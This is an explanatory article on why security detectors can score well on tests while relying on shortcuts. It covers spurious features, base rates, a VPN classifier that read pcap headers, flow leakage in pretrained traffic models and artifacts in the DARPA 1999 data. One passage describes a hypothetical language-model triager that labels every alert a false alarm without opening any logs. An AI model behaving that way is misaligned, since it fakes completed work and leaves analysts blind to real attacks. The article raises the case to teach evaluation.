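# Intended and learned behaviour in AI security detectors: how a detector can appear to work while doing something else

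## What a detector is meant to learn and what a test score shows

A security detector is a system that labels an event, a file, a message or a person as a threat or as harmless. Examples include spam filters, antivirus programs, the intrusion detection systems that monitor a company's network and the weapons scanners at a school entrance. Many detectors use signatures, which are patterns that an analyst writes in advance to describe an attack. The system raises an alarm when it finds a match. Beznosov (2012), in a set of university lecture slides titled *Intrusion Detection*, notes that signatures need frequent updates and have difficulty detecting attacks that nobody has described yet. To get around these problems, builders can use machine learning. They collect examples of attacks and of harmless activity, and a training program works out which properties separate the two. Some builders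 skip the training and give a general-purpose language model written instructions on what to look for.

In either case, nobody has written down the rule that the finished detector follows. Its builders infer the rule from results, usually starting with a score on test data. That score is weaker evidence than it seems, because several quite different rules can produce it, and even a detector that follows the right rule can score well and then raise alarms that are nearly all false.

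### From labelled data to an alert

To build a detector of malicious network traffic, for example, developers start with recorded traffic and a label for each record, "attack" or "harmless". In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which reliable labels for malware and network attacks typically do not exist, so researchers use stand-ins such as VirusTotal. This service scans a file with many antivirus products, and its verdicts are not always consistent.

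The builders then split the records at random. They fit the model on the larger part, the training set, and hold back the rest, the test set, until training is finished. Researchers sometimes publish a fixed, labelled collection, called a benchmark, so that others can score and compare their own detectors on it.

The model assigns each record a number, and the builders choose a threshold above which the number counts as an alert. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of real threats that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, is a common way to present a detector's performance. If the builders tune the threshold on the test set, the detector will look better than it is. Arp and colleagues add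 that real traffic varies so much that an operator may not be able to reproduce the chosen balance between recall and false positives.

Once a detector is deployed, its alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems and respond to threats. SOC analysts triage each alert, deciding whether it is a real threat, a false alarm or in need of more investigation. They care about precision, the share of flagged cases that are real threats. A SOC can calculate a detector's precision from its own records, but it has no comparable way to calculate recall, the share of real attacks that the detector flags, because missed attacks never enter the queue.

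### Several rules behind one score

A detector's intended behaviour is the distinction its builders want it to draw, such as between malicious and harmless, and its learned behaviour is the distinction it actually draws. These can differ without affecting the test score. Arp and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which a large share of the attacks come from one region of the network. A model trained on this data may learn to recognise that region's address range and ignore the attack patterns.

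In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 events, half are attacks, and 95% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless events come from one address range. If the builders set aside 2,000 events at random for testing, the test set will have roughly the same make-up as the training set, with about 950 of its 1,000 attacks and about 20 of its 1,000 harmless events coming from the range. A detector that uses only the address, flagging the whole range and ignoring what the traffic does, reaches a recall of 95%, a false-positive rate of 2% and an accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are correct) of 96.5%. Once the attackers rent servers elsewhere, so that only 2% of attacks come from the range, recall falls to 2%, and the alerts are no better than events picked at random.

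The address range here is a spurious feature, a property of the input that correlates with the label in the collected data but has no stable link to the threat. The rule "flag the range" is a shortcut, a rule that scores well on the test data but fails where that correlation no longer holds. If a detector that inspected the traffic itself also scored 96.5%, the builders would face underspecification, where several rules do equally well on the test data and nobody can tell from the score which one the training produced.

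Testing on a random split catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, because it would fail on examples it had not seen. But the test set comes from the same collection as the training set and contains the same accidental patterns, so a detector that relies on those patterns as a shortcut can still score well. Splitting the data again at random doesn't remove this problem, and a larger test set from the same source only measures the shortcut's success more precisely.

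Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, state the condition formally. Their subject is a different one, predicting which optimisation algorithm will do best on a given problem, but the definition carries over. Split the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part, and let $y$ be the correct answer. The authors use the language of conditional independence, which amounts to this:

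$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}}, z_{\text{spurious}}) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}})$$

$$P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}}, z_{\text{spurious}}) = P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}})$$

In training, the spurious feature carries information about the label beyond what the core features give, but in deployment it carries none. Shortcut learning means that the model relies on the spurious feature. In a random split, both halves of the data follow the training pattern, so the test score does not reflect deployment conditions.

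Because the definition is conditional on the core features, an address range can be associated with attacks in deployment and still count as spurious, provided it adds nothing once the detector has taken the traffic itself into account. The definition also depends on which deployment is chosen. Arp and colleagues point out that a correlation that is spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another, depending on the objective, and they advise builders to fix the objective in advance. For example, a firm that wants to block one hostile network for one week has good reason to use the address range. The requirement that a spurious feature add nothing is an idealisation, since in real cases the link often weakens without vanishing.

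An experiment in the same paper by Tanaka and colleagues shows how misleading an ordinary test can be. Some optimisation algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, not the size of the differences between them. Stretching the scale of the values unevenly while keeping their order does not change how these algorithms perform, so a sound prediction of their performance should not change either. Tanaka and colleagues trained a model on a full set of features and tested it before and after the stretching. Its $R^2$, a measure of how well predictions match outcomes, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 both times. The model that relied on a shortcut therefore scored much higher on the ordinary test, and anyone using that test to choose between the two would have picked it.

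An intervention test changes one property of the input and holds the rest fixed, to see whether the decision depends on that property. It gave a clear result here because the right answer provably had not changed. That is usually harder to guarantee in security, but it is possible in some cases, such as when the same attack is replayed from a new address.

### What a good score means when attacks are rare

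Suppose a detector follows exactly the intended rule. A company's systems produce 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are attacks. The base rate, the share of all events that are attacks, is 1 in 10,000. The detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 99 of the 100 attacks but also raises false alerts on 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. Of the 10,098 alerts that reach the SOC that day, 99 are real.

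| | Attacks caught | False alerts | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 99% recall and 1% false positives | 99 of 100 | 9,999 | about 1% | 99.00% |
| Detector that never alerts | 0 of 100 | 0 | undefined | 99.99% |

The detector that never alerts is the more accurate of the two, which is why accuracy is close to useless as a measure here. Precision follows from Bayes' theorem. With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

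$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

On a test set that is half attacks, $b$ is 0.5 and the detector's precision is 99%. In deployment, $b$ is 0.0001 and the precision is about 1%, although its recall and false-positive rate are the same. For half of the alerts to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to intrusion detection. Axelsson concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. The calculation, which Beznosov reproduces, assumes 1,000,000 audit records a day, two intrusions and ten records per intrusion, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real. Cutting recall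 to 70% lowers that share only to about 58%, whereas raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson assumed a single security officer who would tolerate half the alarms being false, and thought even this generous because most operators would have lost faith in the system by then.

Researchers can calculate their figures correctly and still overlook the problem. Arp and colleagues built a dataset with one attack for every hundred harmless cases and drew a detector's ROC curve on it. The curve looks excellent because the detector reaches 99% recall at a 1% false positive rate, but at that point it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. They recommend reporting precision and recall for rare threats, but warn that precision will also mislead if the test set has a higher proportion of attacks than the real world.

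### Three faults that need different tests

When the base rate is low, a detector that works entirely as intended can still have low precision, simply because of the arithmetic. Faults in the detector itself are of three kinds, which people often confuse.

A detector may use a shortcut, basing its decision on a part of the input that has no stable link to the threat. Besides intervention tests, researchers look for shortcuts with attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to one decision, and with surrogate models, which are simple, readable models fitted to imitate the complex one. Arp and colleagues recommend such explanation techniques but acknowledge their limitations. Testing on data from another network or a later year can also expose a shortcut, provided the new data lacks the accidental pattern in the original data.

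A detector may give a verdict without investigating the alert. Suppose a language model triages the 10,098 alerts above by answering "false alarm" every time, without opening a log file. It is right in 99% of cases but misses every attack that the first detector caught. An attribution method would help little here, because the verdict may not depend on any feature of the alert, even a spurious one. A record of what the model opened and queried before it answered is more useful evidence.

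A detector may also respond to the right things and flag real threats, but miss most of them. Its sensor may be weak, or somebody may have set the threshold high to reduce false alarms. To establish this, testers must count both the threats it catches and those it misses, which requires knowing about the threats independently of the detector, for instance by staging them.

A detector that catches every attack in a staged test may still miss kinds of attack that the test left out. Arp and colleagues note that researchers often evaluate detection methods only in a closed world, meaning on a limited variety of cases and without allowing for change over time.

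### The neural network that learned the weather

Practitioners illustrate shortcuts with a story about tanks. In the version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published in 1992, the army trained an early neural network to recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees. The network learned to separate photographs with tanks from photographs without them, including ones it had not seen in training. To make sure, the researchers took more photographs in the same woods, and the network failed completely on these. Somebody then noticed that the original photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the ones without tanks on a cloudy day.

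The tank story correctly illustrates what a held-out test can miss, since the held-out photographs came from the same two days as the rest, but it probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern gathered dozens of retellings and found no primary source for any of them. When writers give a citation at all, it tends to lead back to Dreyfus. The details also vary widely. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, the sunny photographs show the tanks in some versions and the empty forest in others, and the failure is discovered within hours, in front of visiting officers, or in the field. In some versions the network already fails on the held-out photographs, which would be a different and more ordinary problem.

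Gwern thinks the rumour probably began with a question. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in a 2013 email that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not claim that anyone confirmed this. Gwern tentatively connects the talk to work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall at the company Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. They considered brightness from the start, and one of their processing steps removes absolute brightness from the image. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why no published rebuttal stopped the rumour.

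Gwern also concludes that the story exaggerates a real problem. Modern image networks train on huge collections from many photographers and cameras, so no single accidental feature is common to all the images. When Torralba and Efros compared image collections in 2011, a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% on its own collection to 36% on another, but accuracy did not fall to near zero for any pair they compared. Gwern argues that if the fault were common and serious, people would have plenty of true examples to cite instead of a legend.

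Gwern's point is fair for photographs but carries over poorly to security, where the conditions behind his optimism often do not hold. Arp and colleagues describe a field with few public sources of data, in which researchers commonly combine material from different places or generate it artificially. If the attacks come from one source and the harmless cases from another, the detector can learn to tell the sources apart, much as the network in the legend learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Attackers also adapt, and may find a model that relies on only a few features easier to evade. Gwern's advice to drop the legend and use documented cases is still sound, and security has several.

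A well-documented early example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse that toured Germany in the early 1900s and seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans was reacting to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst established this in 1907 by varying whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

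### How common the problem is in published research

In 2022, Arp and colleagues published the first broad count of machine-learning pitfalls in security research. They checked 30 papers from the preceding ten years at the four leading security conferences for ten pitfalls, choosing the papers as representative examples rather than at random. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, then resolved their disagreements with a third present. Agreement before that discussion was high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832, where 1 is perfect).

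Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias, meaning data that does not represent the real problem, affected 90% at least in part. Data snooping, in which training uses information that would not be available in practice, affected 73% at least in part. The reviewers found spurious correlations in 20%. That figure is better read as a minimum, because the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt, and where a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions, they often could not tell from the text whether the model relied on a shortcut. The study also reran published methods for tasks such as intrusion detection, Android malware detection and source code analysis, and found shortcuts there too.

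The team invited 135 authors from the 30 papers to respond, and 49 did, representing 13 of the papers. All of them accepted that their work might suffer from at least one pitfall, though on average they agreed with only 63% of the findings about their own papers. The reviewers had marked the base-rate fallacy as present in 10% of the papers, but 77% of the responding authors thought it was frequent in the field. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shortened version of the survey, repeats its results without adding papers.

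In a successor study, *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined all 72 papers on language models and security that they identified at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers again checked each paper for nine pitfalls, and every paper had at least one. The reported rate for spurious correlations was 31%, but this includes seventeen papers where the reviewers rated the pitfall only "likely present", a label they used when the risk was high and explicit evidence was missing. They rated it present in four papers and partly present in one. Only two of the papers discussed the pitfall.

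The difference between 31% and the earlier 20% does not show that the problem got worse, because the 2022 study had no category for "likely present". On the strict label, the later figure is 5.6%, which is lower than the earlier 20%. The two surveys are also not independent, since three researchers, including Arp, worked on both. In both surveys, reviewers who had the full paper often could not determine whether a detector used a shortcut.

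Language models make test scores harder to interpret in two ways. First, a builder who fine-tunes a model can keep the test data out of the fine-tuning data but can't control the pretraining data, which may well include a public benchmark. Evertz and colleagues rated such leakage as at least likely in 65% of the papers they reviewed. When they deliberately leaked 20% of the test data into fine-tuning in an experiment on finding software vulnerabilities, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 0.08 to 0.11. Second, a name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions that behave differently. The team rebuilt a published hate speech detector and ran it on three of them. The oldest had a recall of 82%. Another, with the same prompt template and test posts, had a recall of 41% and a higher precision, because it applied a stricter standard for what counts as hate.

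## A VPN traffic detector that read file headers

A virtual private network (VPN) carries a device's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a remote server. A company's firewall cannot inspect the traffic inside the tunnel, so network operators want at least to know when somebody is using a VPN. In 2017 Wei Wang and four co-authors published a neural network that distinguishes VPN sessions from ordinary ones. Its precision and recall on the test data were 99.9% or higher for both classes.

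The code and dataset were public, so Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) could rebuild the network for *AI/ML for Network Security* and examine how it classified traffic. They found that it had learned to recognise the format of the recordings.

### One byte position, two meanings

The network takes the first 784 bytes of a session, enough to fill a 28 by 28 grid, and treats each byte as a feature with a value from 0 to 255. Those bytes come from a pcap file, the usual format for recorded traffic. The first 24 bytes describe the file, the next 16 give the time and length of the first packet, and the packet itself starts at byte 40, counting from 0. If the recording comes from an Ethernet network, the packet starts with an Ethernet header, which holds the hardware addresses of the receiving and sending machines. The IP header comes next and holds the internet addresses and the protocol.

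All the ordinary samples in the ISCXVPN2016 dataset have an Ethernet header, but roughly 90% of the VPN samples do not. In the VPN samples without one, the IP header starts at byte 40, where the ordinary samples have a hardware address, so from that byte on, the same position holds different information in the two classes.

| Byte | VPN sample without Ethernet header | Ordinary sample |
|---|---|---|
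| 43 | Part of the packet's total length | Fourth byte of the receiver's hardware address |
| 47 | Part of the fragment offset | Second byte of the sender's hardware address |
| 49 | Protocol number (6 for TCP, 17 for UDP) | Fourth byte of the sender's hardware address |

(The sentence on byte 47 in the paper by Jacobs and colleagues has the two classes the wrong way round. The table follows the byte layout that they print.)

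Jacobs and colleagues do not say how the difference arose, but the dataset's makers probably recorded most VPN sessions on the virtual network interface that VPN software creates, which has no Ethernet layer. If so, the recordings show packets before the VPN encrypts them, and a monitor elsewhere on the network never captures them in that form. Whatever the cause, a monitor that records all its traffic at one point writes the same kind of header for every session, so the difference between the classes disappears.

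### How Trustee copies a detector into a decision tree

Jacobs and colleagues found the fault with a tool of their own, Trustee. It fits a surrogate model to a detector, in this case a decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions about single features that ends in a label. Trustee needs a dataset, normally the one that trained the detector, and a way to query the detector. With the settings that its makers suggest as a starting point, it works like this:

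1. Trustee runs the training inputs through the detector and replaces the original labels with the detector's answers.
2. It draws 30% of these records at random, fits a tree to one part of them and tests the tree on the rest.
3. Where the tree and the detector disagree, it adds the record to the pool again with the detector's answer, so that later trees see more of the difficult cases. It goes through steps 2 and 3 fifty times.
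4. It keeps the tree with the highest fidelity. For a classifier, fidelity is the F1 score that the tree gets when the detector's answers count as correct.
5. It prunes this tree to the ten branches that classify the most records.
6. It repeats the whole procedure ten times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the other nine.

An expert then reads the tree and judges whether its questions make sense for the task.

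Fidelity is different from accuracy, because a tree that imitates a detector faithfully also copies its mistakes. This is intended, since the tree is meant to describe the detector, not the traffic. Pruning reduces fidelity somewhat, but an unpruned tree can have thousands of nodes, too many for anyone to read. The last step reduces the risk of ending up with an unusual tree because of an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues skipped it and ran Trustee fifty times on an intrusion detector, a few of the trees agreed with the others only about 80% of the time.

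The expert's part is hard to automate. A tiny tree with high fidelity suggests a shortcut, but Jacobs and colleagues note that it can also mean the problem is easy and never needed machine learning. They also warn that a detector can still be faulty when its tree shows nothing suspicious. They tried Trustee on seven published models, including a classifier for the Heartbleed attack and the anomaly detector Kitsune, and reported an actual or possible fault in every one.

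### A tree with three questions

For the VPN network, Trustee produced a tree with only three questions, so there was nothing to prune. On the test cases from the 2017 paper, the tree gave the same answer as the network every time, a fidelity of 1.00.

The tree first checks whether byte 49 is 17 or less. In a VPN sample without an Ethernet header, this byte is the protocol number, which is always 6 or 17 because all the VPN traffic used TCP or UDP. In an ordinary sample, it is a more or less arbitrary byte from the sending machine's hardware address, and for two of the machines that produced ordinary traffic, its value was below 17. The other two checks, on bytes 43 and 47, separate the remaining samples on either side of the first split, about 1% of the samples each.

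An engineer who knows the file format can see that none of this has anything to do with VPNs, but the tree alone was not enough to find the fault. Jacobs and colleagues also had to open the recordings, work out what the three bytes represented and notice the missing headers.

### What happened when the three bytes changed

Jacobs and colleagues altered those three bytes (43, 47 and 49) in the VPN samples to look like bytes from random ordinary samples. If the tree described the network completely, the network would now label every VPN sample as ordinary, but its scores did not change. The team then altered longer stretches of the input.

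| Bytes altered | What they hold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | The bytes in the tree | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | Recorded packet length and the start of the packet | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | The same, plus the file header and recording time | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | The same, plus the next 64 bytes | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

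Jacobs and colleagues write that the network found alternative shortcuts. Since they changed only the validation data and did not retrain the network, it must have learned those shortcuts during its original training. The drop from 0.856 to 0.734 suggests that some of them lay outside the network traffic, because the only additional bytes altered there were 0 to 31, which contain just the file header and the time of the recording. Byte 23 is one candidate, though the team did not test it alone. In the two samples that the paper prints, it is 1 for the ordinary session and 101 for the VPN session, which are the pcap codes for "Ethernet" and "no link header".

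The last row's high precision, low recall and even lower F1 fit a network that puts nearly every session into the same class. They compare this row to flipping a coin, but a coin would score about 0.5 in all three columns.

Jacobs and colleagues say that they reproduced the published results, but the untampered score in the table is 0.955, compared with the published 0.999, and the paper does not explain the gap. The rows can still be compared with one another, though they do not show how far the network's score fell from the published one.

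The tampering test also has limits. Jacobs and colleagues say that altered inputs need to stay realistic, and 128 random bytes at the start of a file are not. A network can fail on such input simply because it has never seen anything like it. The altered bytes also include port numbers, which can be fair evidence of a VPN. The collapse in the last row is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than the drop caused by altering the first 32 bytes, which no legitimate rule would use.

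### Why a faithful tree can leave things out

It may seem odd that a tree can match every decision and still miss most of what the network uses. The explanation lies in how fidelity works. Let $f$ be the network, $T$ the tree and $D$ the recorded data. Perfect fidelity means

$$P_{x \sim D}\big(T(x) = f(x)\big) = 1$$

The fidelity score covers only inputs like those in $D$. Suppose that each of thirty bytes separates the two classes, and the network combines the evidence from all thirty. A tree needs only one of those bytes to reproduce every classification the network makes on $D$, so it doesn't use the others. If that byte is changed, the tree's output changes, but the network's may not, because the other twenty-nine bytes still indicate the original class. $D$ contains no samples altered in this way, so the fidelity score doesn't measure this difference.

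A surrogate tree therefore shows a rule that is enough to imitate the detector on the data at hand, but not that the detector uses only that rule. Removing only the three bytes would not have solved the problem. The tree was still useful because it led the team to the right part of the file and gave them a specific prediction to test.

Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, who made Trustee, have since acknowledged another limit, that decision trees cannot imitate every complex model. They did so in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, a January 2025 editorial that was not peer reviewed. Its main claim is that none of the nine models they examined is credible. The models came from eight reproducible papers, including the VPN network's, which had 953 citations by then. In each case they traced the problem to the training data. They found the papers through what they call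 an informal, ad hoc survey, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field.

### Pretrained classifiers and the packets they had already seen

Two of the nine models, ET-BERT and YaTC, are of a newer type that uses the training method behind language models. An encoder is first trained on large amounts of unlabelled traffic, for instance by predicting hidden bytes, and then fine-tuned on a smaller labelled set. The encoder turns a packet into a list of numbers, which a small classifier turns into a label. Published accuracies reach 98%, even on encrypted traffic. This should raise suspicion, because properly encrypted bytes look random and contain no predictable pattern.

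In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) tested five such models and their own model, Pcap-Encoder, on six tasks from three public datasets. The hardest task was to identify which of 120 websites a packet belonged to.

The main problem they found was that earlier studies of single packets had divided the packets at random, so packets from the same flow (the series of packets that make up one connection) ended up in both the training set and the test set. In TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, each side numbers its data from a random starting point, and all the packets of a flow have numbers close together. Their timestamps are also close together. A model can use these values to match a test packet to a flow from training and repeat that flow's label, but this doesn't work on a new connection.

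Zhao and colleagues compared this per-packet split with a per-flow split, which puts all the packets from a flow in the same set, either training or test. They trained each model both with the encoder frozen, so that only the small classifier on top learned from the labels, and with the encoder unfrozen, so that the whole model could change. The frozen results show what the pretraining contributed. The table gives the accuracy on the website task.

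| Model | Per-packet split, unfrozen | Per-flow split, unfrozen | Per-flow split, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% | 10.9% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% | 15.5% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% | 8.8% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% | 29.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% | 1.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Class balancing may explain part of the drop between the first two columns. For the per-flow split, the team also discarded training data to balance the classes, and in a related test ET-BERT did better with the original proportions.

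Zhao and colleagues got cleaner evidence from an intervention test on ET-BERT. They took the model with 97.4% accuracy and randomised the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in the test packets. Accuracy fell to 19.5%. When they removed these fields from the training data as well, accuracy recovered to 52.2%. This was well above the 28.0% from the per-flow split, which suggests that other traces of the flow remained as shortcuts, as happened with the VPN network.

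Pretraining mattered very little for ET-BERT's main result. When the team replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and fine-tuned the model as before, it still reached 97.1%.

Simple models did well in the same tests. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used header fields that network experts had picked by hand. On the website task with the per-flow split, it reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for all classes) of 78.0. Pcap-Encoder scored 63.7 with its encoder frozen and 69.2 with it unfrozen.

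Zhao and colleagues describe Pcap-Encoder as the only model that provides a useful representation of traffic, but their results weaken that claim. Pcap-Encoder reads IP addresses, whereas the data preparation for most rival models deletes or scrambles them. Without addresses, its macro F1 on the website task falls from 63.7 to 13.0, while TrafficFormer, which works with randomised addresses, scores 24.0 with a frozen encoder. The random forest's score also drops without addresses, to 39.4. A model that depends on addresses has not learned much about traffic, although addresses can be a valid clue to a website.

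The same caution applies to the original task of detecting VPN traffic. On the ISCX dataset, which the 2017 network also used, Pcap-Encoder reached 99.9% and the other five models reached between 75% and 91%, all with frozen encoders and the per-flow split. Zhao and colleagues set the task aside as too easy and did not report how well Pcap-Encoder does on it without addresses.

Pretrained classifiers can still do well under some conditions. When the models could see several packets of a flow at once and the encoder could be updated during training, netFound identified the website in 90.8% of cases on the per-flow split. Its inputs include packet sizes and the time between packets, which encryption does not hide.

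### Looking for shortcuts in the data instead of the model

Trustee needs a trained model to examine. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, object that its findings then depend on that particular model and on the type of explanation. Their alternative, BiasSeeker, examines the dataset before anybody trains on it. It extracts every header field from every packet and measures how strongly each field $X$ goes with the label $Y$, using adjusted mutual information:

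$$\text{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, or how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label. $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the mutual information expected by chance if the labels were shuffled, and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied a quantity is. A score of 0 means no more than chance and 1 means a perfect match. An expert then reviews the top-ranked fields and decides which ones should not predict the label.

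Wang and colleagues ran this on 19 public datasets and sorted the suspect fields into three groups. Some fields, such as addresses, ports and the server name that a browser sends unencrypted, identify the source directly. Others, such as sequence numbers and timestamps, identify a session by their absolute values, although the differences between successive values are informative. The remaining fields reflect the network's condition. When the researchers compared recordings of the same apps on a fast, stable connection and on a slow, unreliable one, the distribution of the TCP window size (how much data a machine is ready to receive) changed far more than that of the packet length. The divergence was 2.36 for window size and 0.06 for packet length.

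The ranking can miss fields that a model exploits. Two fields can predict the label well together even if neither does alone, and a field weakly related to the label can help a model without making the top ten. These cases undercut Wang and colleagues' argument that any field a model exploits must share information with the label and will therefore rank near the top. BiasSeeker also works on fields that a parser has already put in their proper places, so it is not built to catch a misalignment of raw bytes like the one in the VPN data.

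To see how much the suspect fields matter, the team masked them and measured the accuracy of NetMamba and an ordinary decision tree on six datasets. On ISCXVPN2016, which they divided into 13 classes, randomising addresses and ports cut NetMamba's accuracy from 88.5% to 78.2% and the decision tree's from 91.3% to 83.4%. Randomising the sequence and acknowledgement numbers made almost no difference there or on the website dataset, where NetMamba's accuracy went from 98.9% to 98.8%.

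The experiments behind that last result and ET-BERT's collapse on the same dataset measure different things, so the results can seem contradictory without being so. Wang and colleagues kept flows whole when they split the data, so sequence numbers could not link a test packet to a flow from training. They also used only 18 of the 120 websites and appear to have fine-tuned the models on the masked data, which would let a model learn to use other information. Zhao and colleagues changed the fields after training, so their test shows what a finished model depends on. Masking a field before training instead shows whether a model can learn to do without it.

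The effect of a field also varies with the model and the dataset. On traffic from the commercial service Surfshark VPN, setting the sequence and acknowledgement numbers to zero lowered NetMamba's accuracy by about ten percentage points and the decision tree's by little more than one. In Wang and colleagues' own table, setting the server name to zero slightly improved NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six datasets, although they state that removing either the server name or the addresses and ports lowers accuracy noticeably on all six.

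Some researchers now routinely remove the server name. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) proposes a new classifier and reports a comparison on strongly encrypted traffic in which every method runs without the server name. The location of the useful information still varied between datasets. It was in the raw bytes for weakly encrypted malware traffic generated by similar code, and mainly in the sequence of packets for strongly encrypted website traffic. Researchers therefore still need to examine each dataset, even after removing a standard list of fields. Zhao and colleagues give a more basic reason to do so, citing a review of the field, *SoK* (2025), which found that substantial portions of the public datasets for encrypted traffic are not encrypted at all.

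## Intrusion detectors trained on staged attacks

To train and test a network intrusion detector, researchers need recordings of traffic with every attack labelled. They can rarely get these from a working network, because its traffic contains private email and passwords and its owners do not know which connections were hostile. Researchers usually cannot attack a live network for ethical reasons, and Arp and colleagues point out that simulation is then the only option. Research teams therefore build a small network, write programs that imitate its users, and attack it from machines they control.

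Staged attacks are easy to label because the team running them knows which machine attacked and when. But the attacks also come from a few machines and tools and fall within certain hours, while the harmless traffic comes from other machines and programs. A detector can score well by recognising any of these differences.

### Attacks that one byte could identify

In 1998 and 1999, MIT Lincoln Laboratory staged two datasets for DARPA, the US military's research agency, which became widely used public benchmarks. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes how the 1999 network imitated an Air Force base. Software simulated hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers, who sent email, browsed websites and sometimes mistyped their passwords. The team launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types. It used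 a staged network so that the attacks would not disrupt real Air Force systems and so that it could share the recordings without privacy or security concerns.

To make the data realistic, the team matched the traffic to measurements from one base and tuned the words in the emails so that an existing Air Force detector would raise about as many false alarms as it did in service. Lippmann and colleagues still warned that false alarm rates on the data might not be representative of any working network.

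Two of the three training weeks contain no attacks, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* page. They were meant for anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) reported that one of their own anomaly detectors was detecting many attacks by their time-to-live (TTL), a counter in the packet header that each router lowers by one so that packets don't circulate forever. The attack packets had a TTL one lower than the background traffic, even when both carried the same internet address. Mahoney and Chan attributed this to the use of one physical machine to generate the attacks and another to generate the background traffic.

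To test how well a detector could do by relying on such accidents, Mahoney and Chan built one that "could not possibly work". It checks a single byte of the packet that opens each incoming connection. In training, it records which of the 256 possible values occur. In testing, it raises an alarm when a new value appears, unless another new value appeared in the previous minute. They tried it on 177 attacks, first with the original data and then with an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server mixed into both the training and the test data.

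| Byte examined | Attacks found, original data | False alarms | Attacks found, mixed data | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Source address, first byte | 64 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| TTL | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |

The best version found 45% of the attacks. The top four systems in the official 1999 evaluation had found 40% to 55%, with up to 100 false alarms allowed. The comparison is rough because the organisers scored each system only on the kinds of attack it was designed to find.

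The detector did so well because only 29 outside addresses opened connections in the simulation's two attack-free weeks, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic. A new address was therefore a strong sign of an attack in the simulation, but a public web server receives new visitors all the time. Once the real traffic was in the training data, every value of the third byte had already occurred, so the detector never raised an alarm on that byte. The first byte still revealed only one attack, a flood that forges its source address from unassigned ranges, and an unassigned address is a sound reason to raise an alarm.

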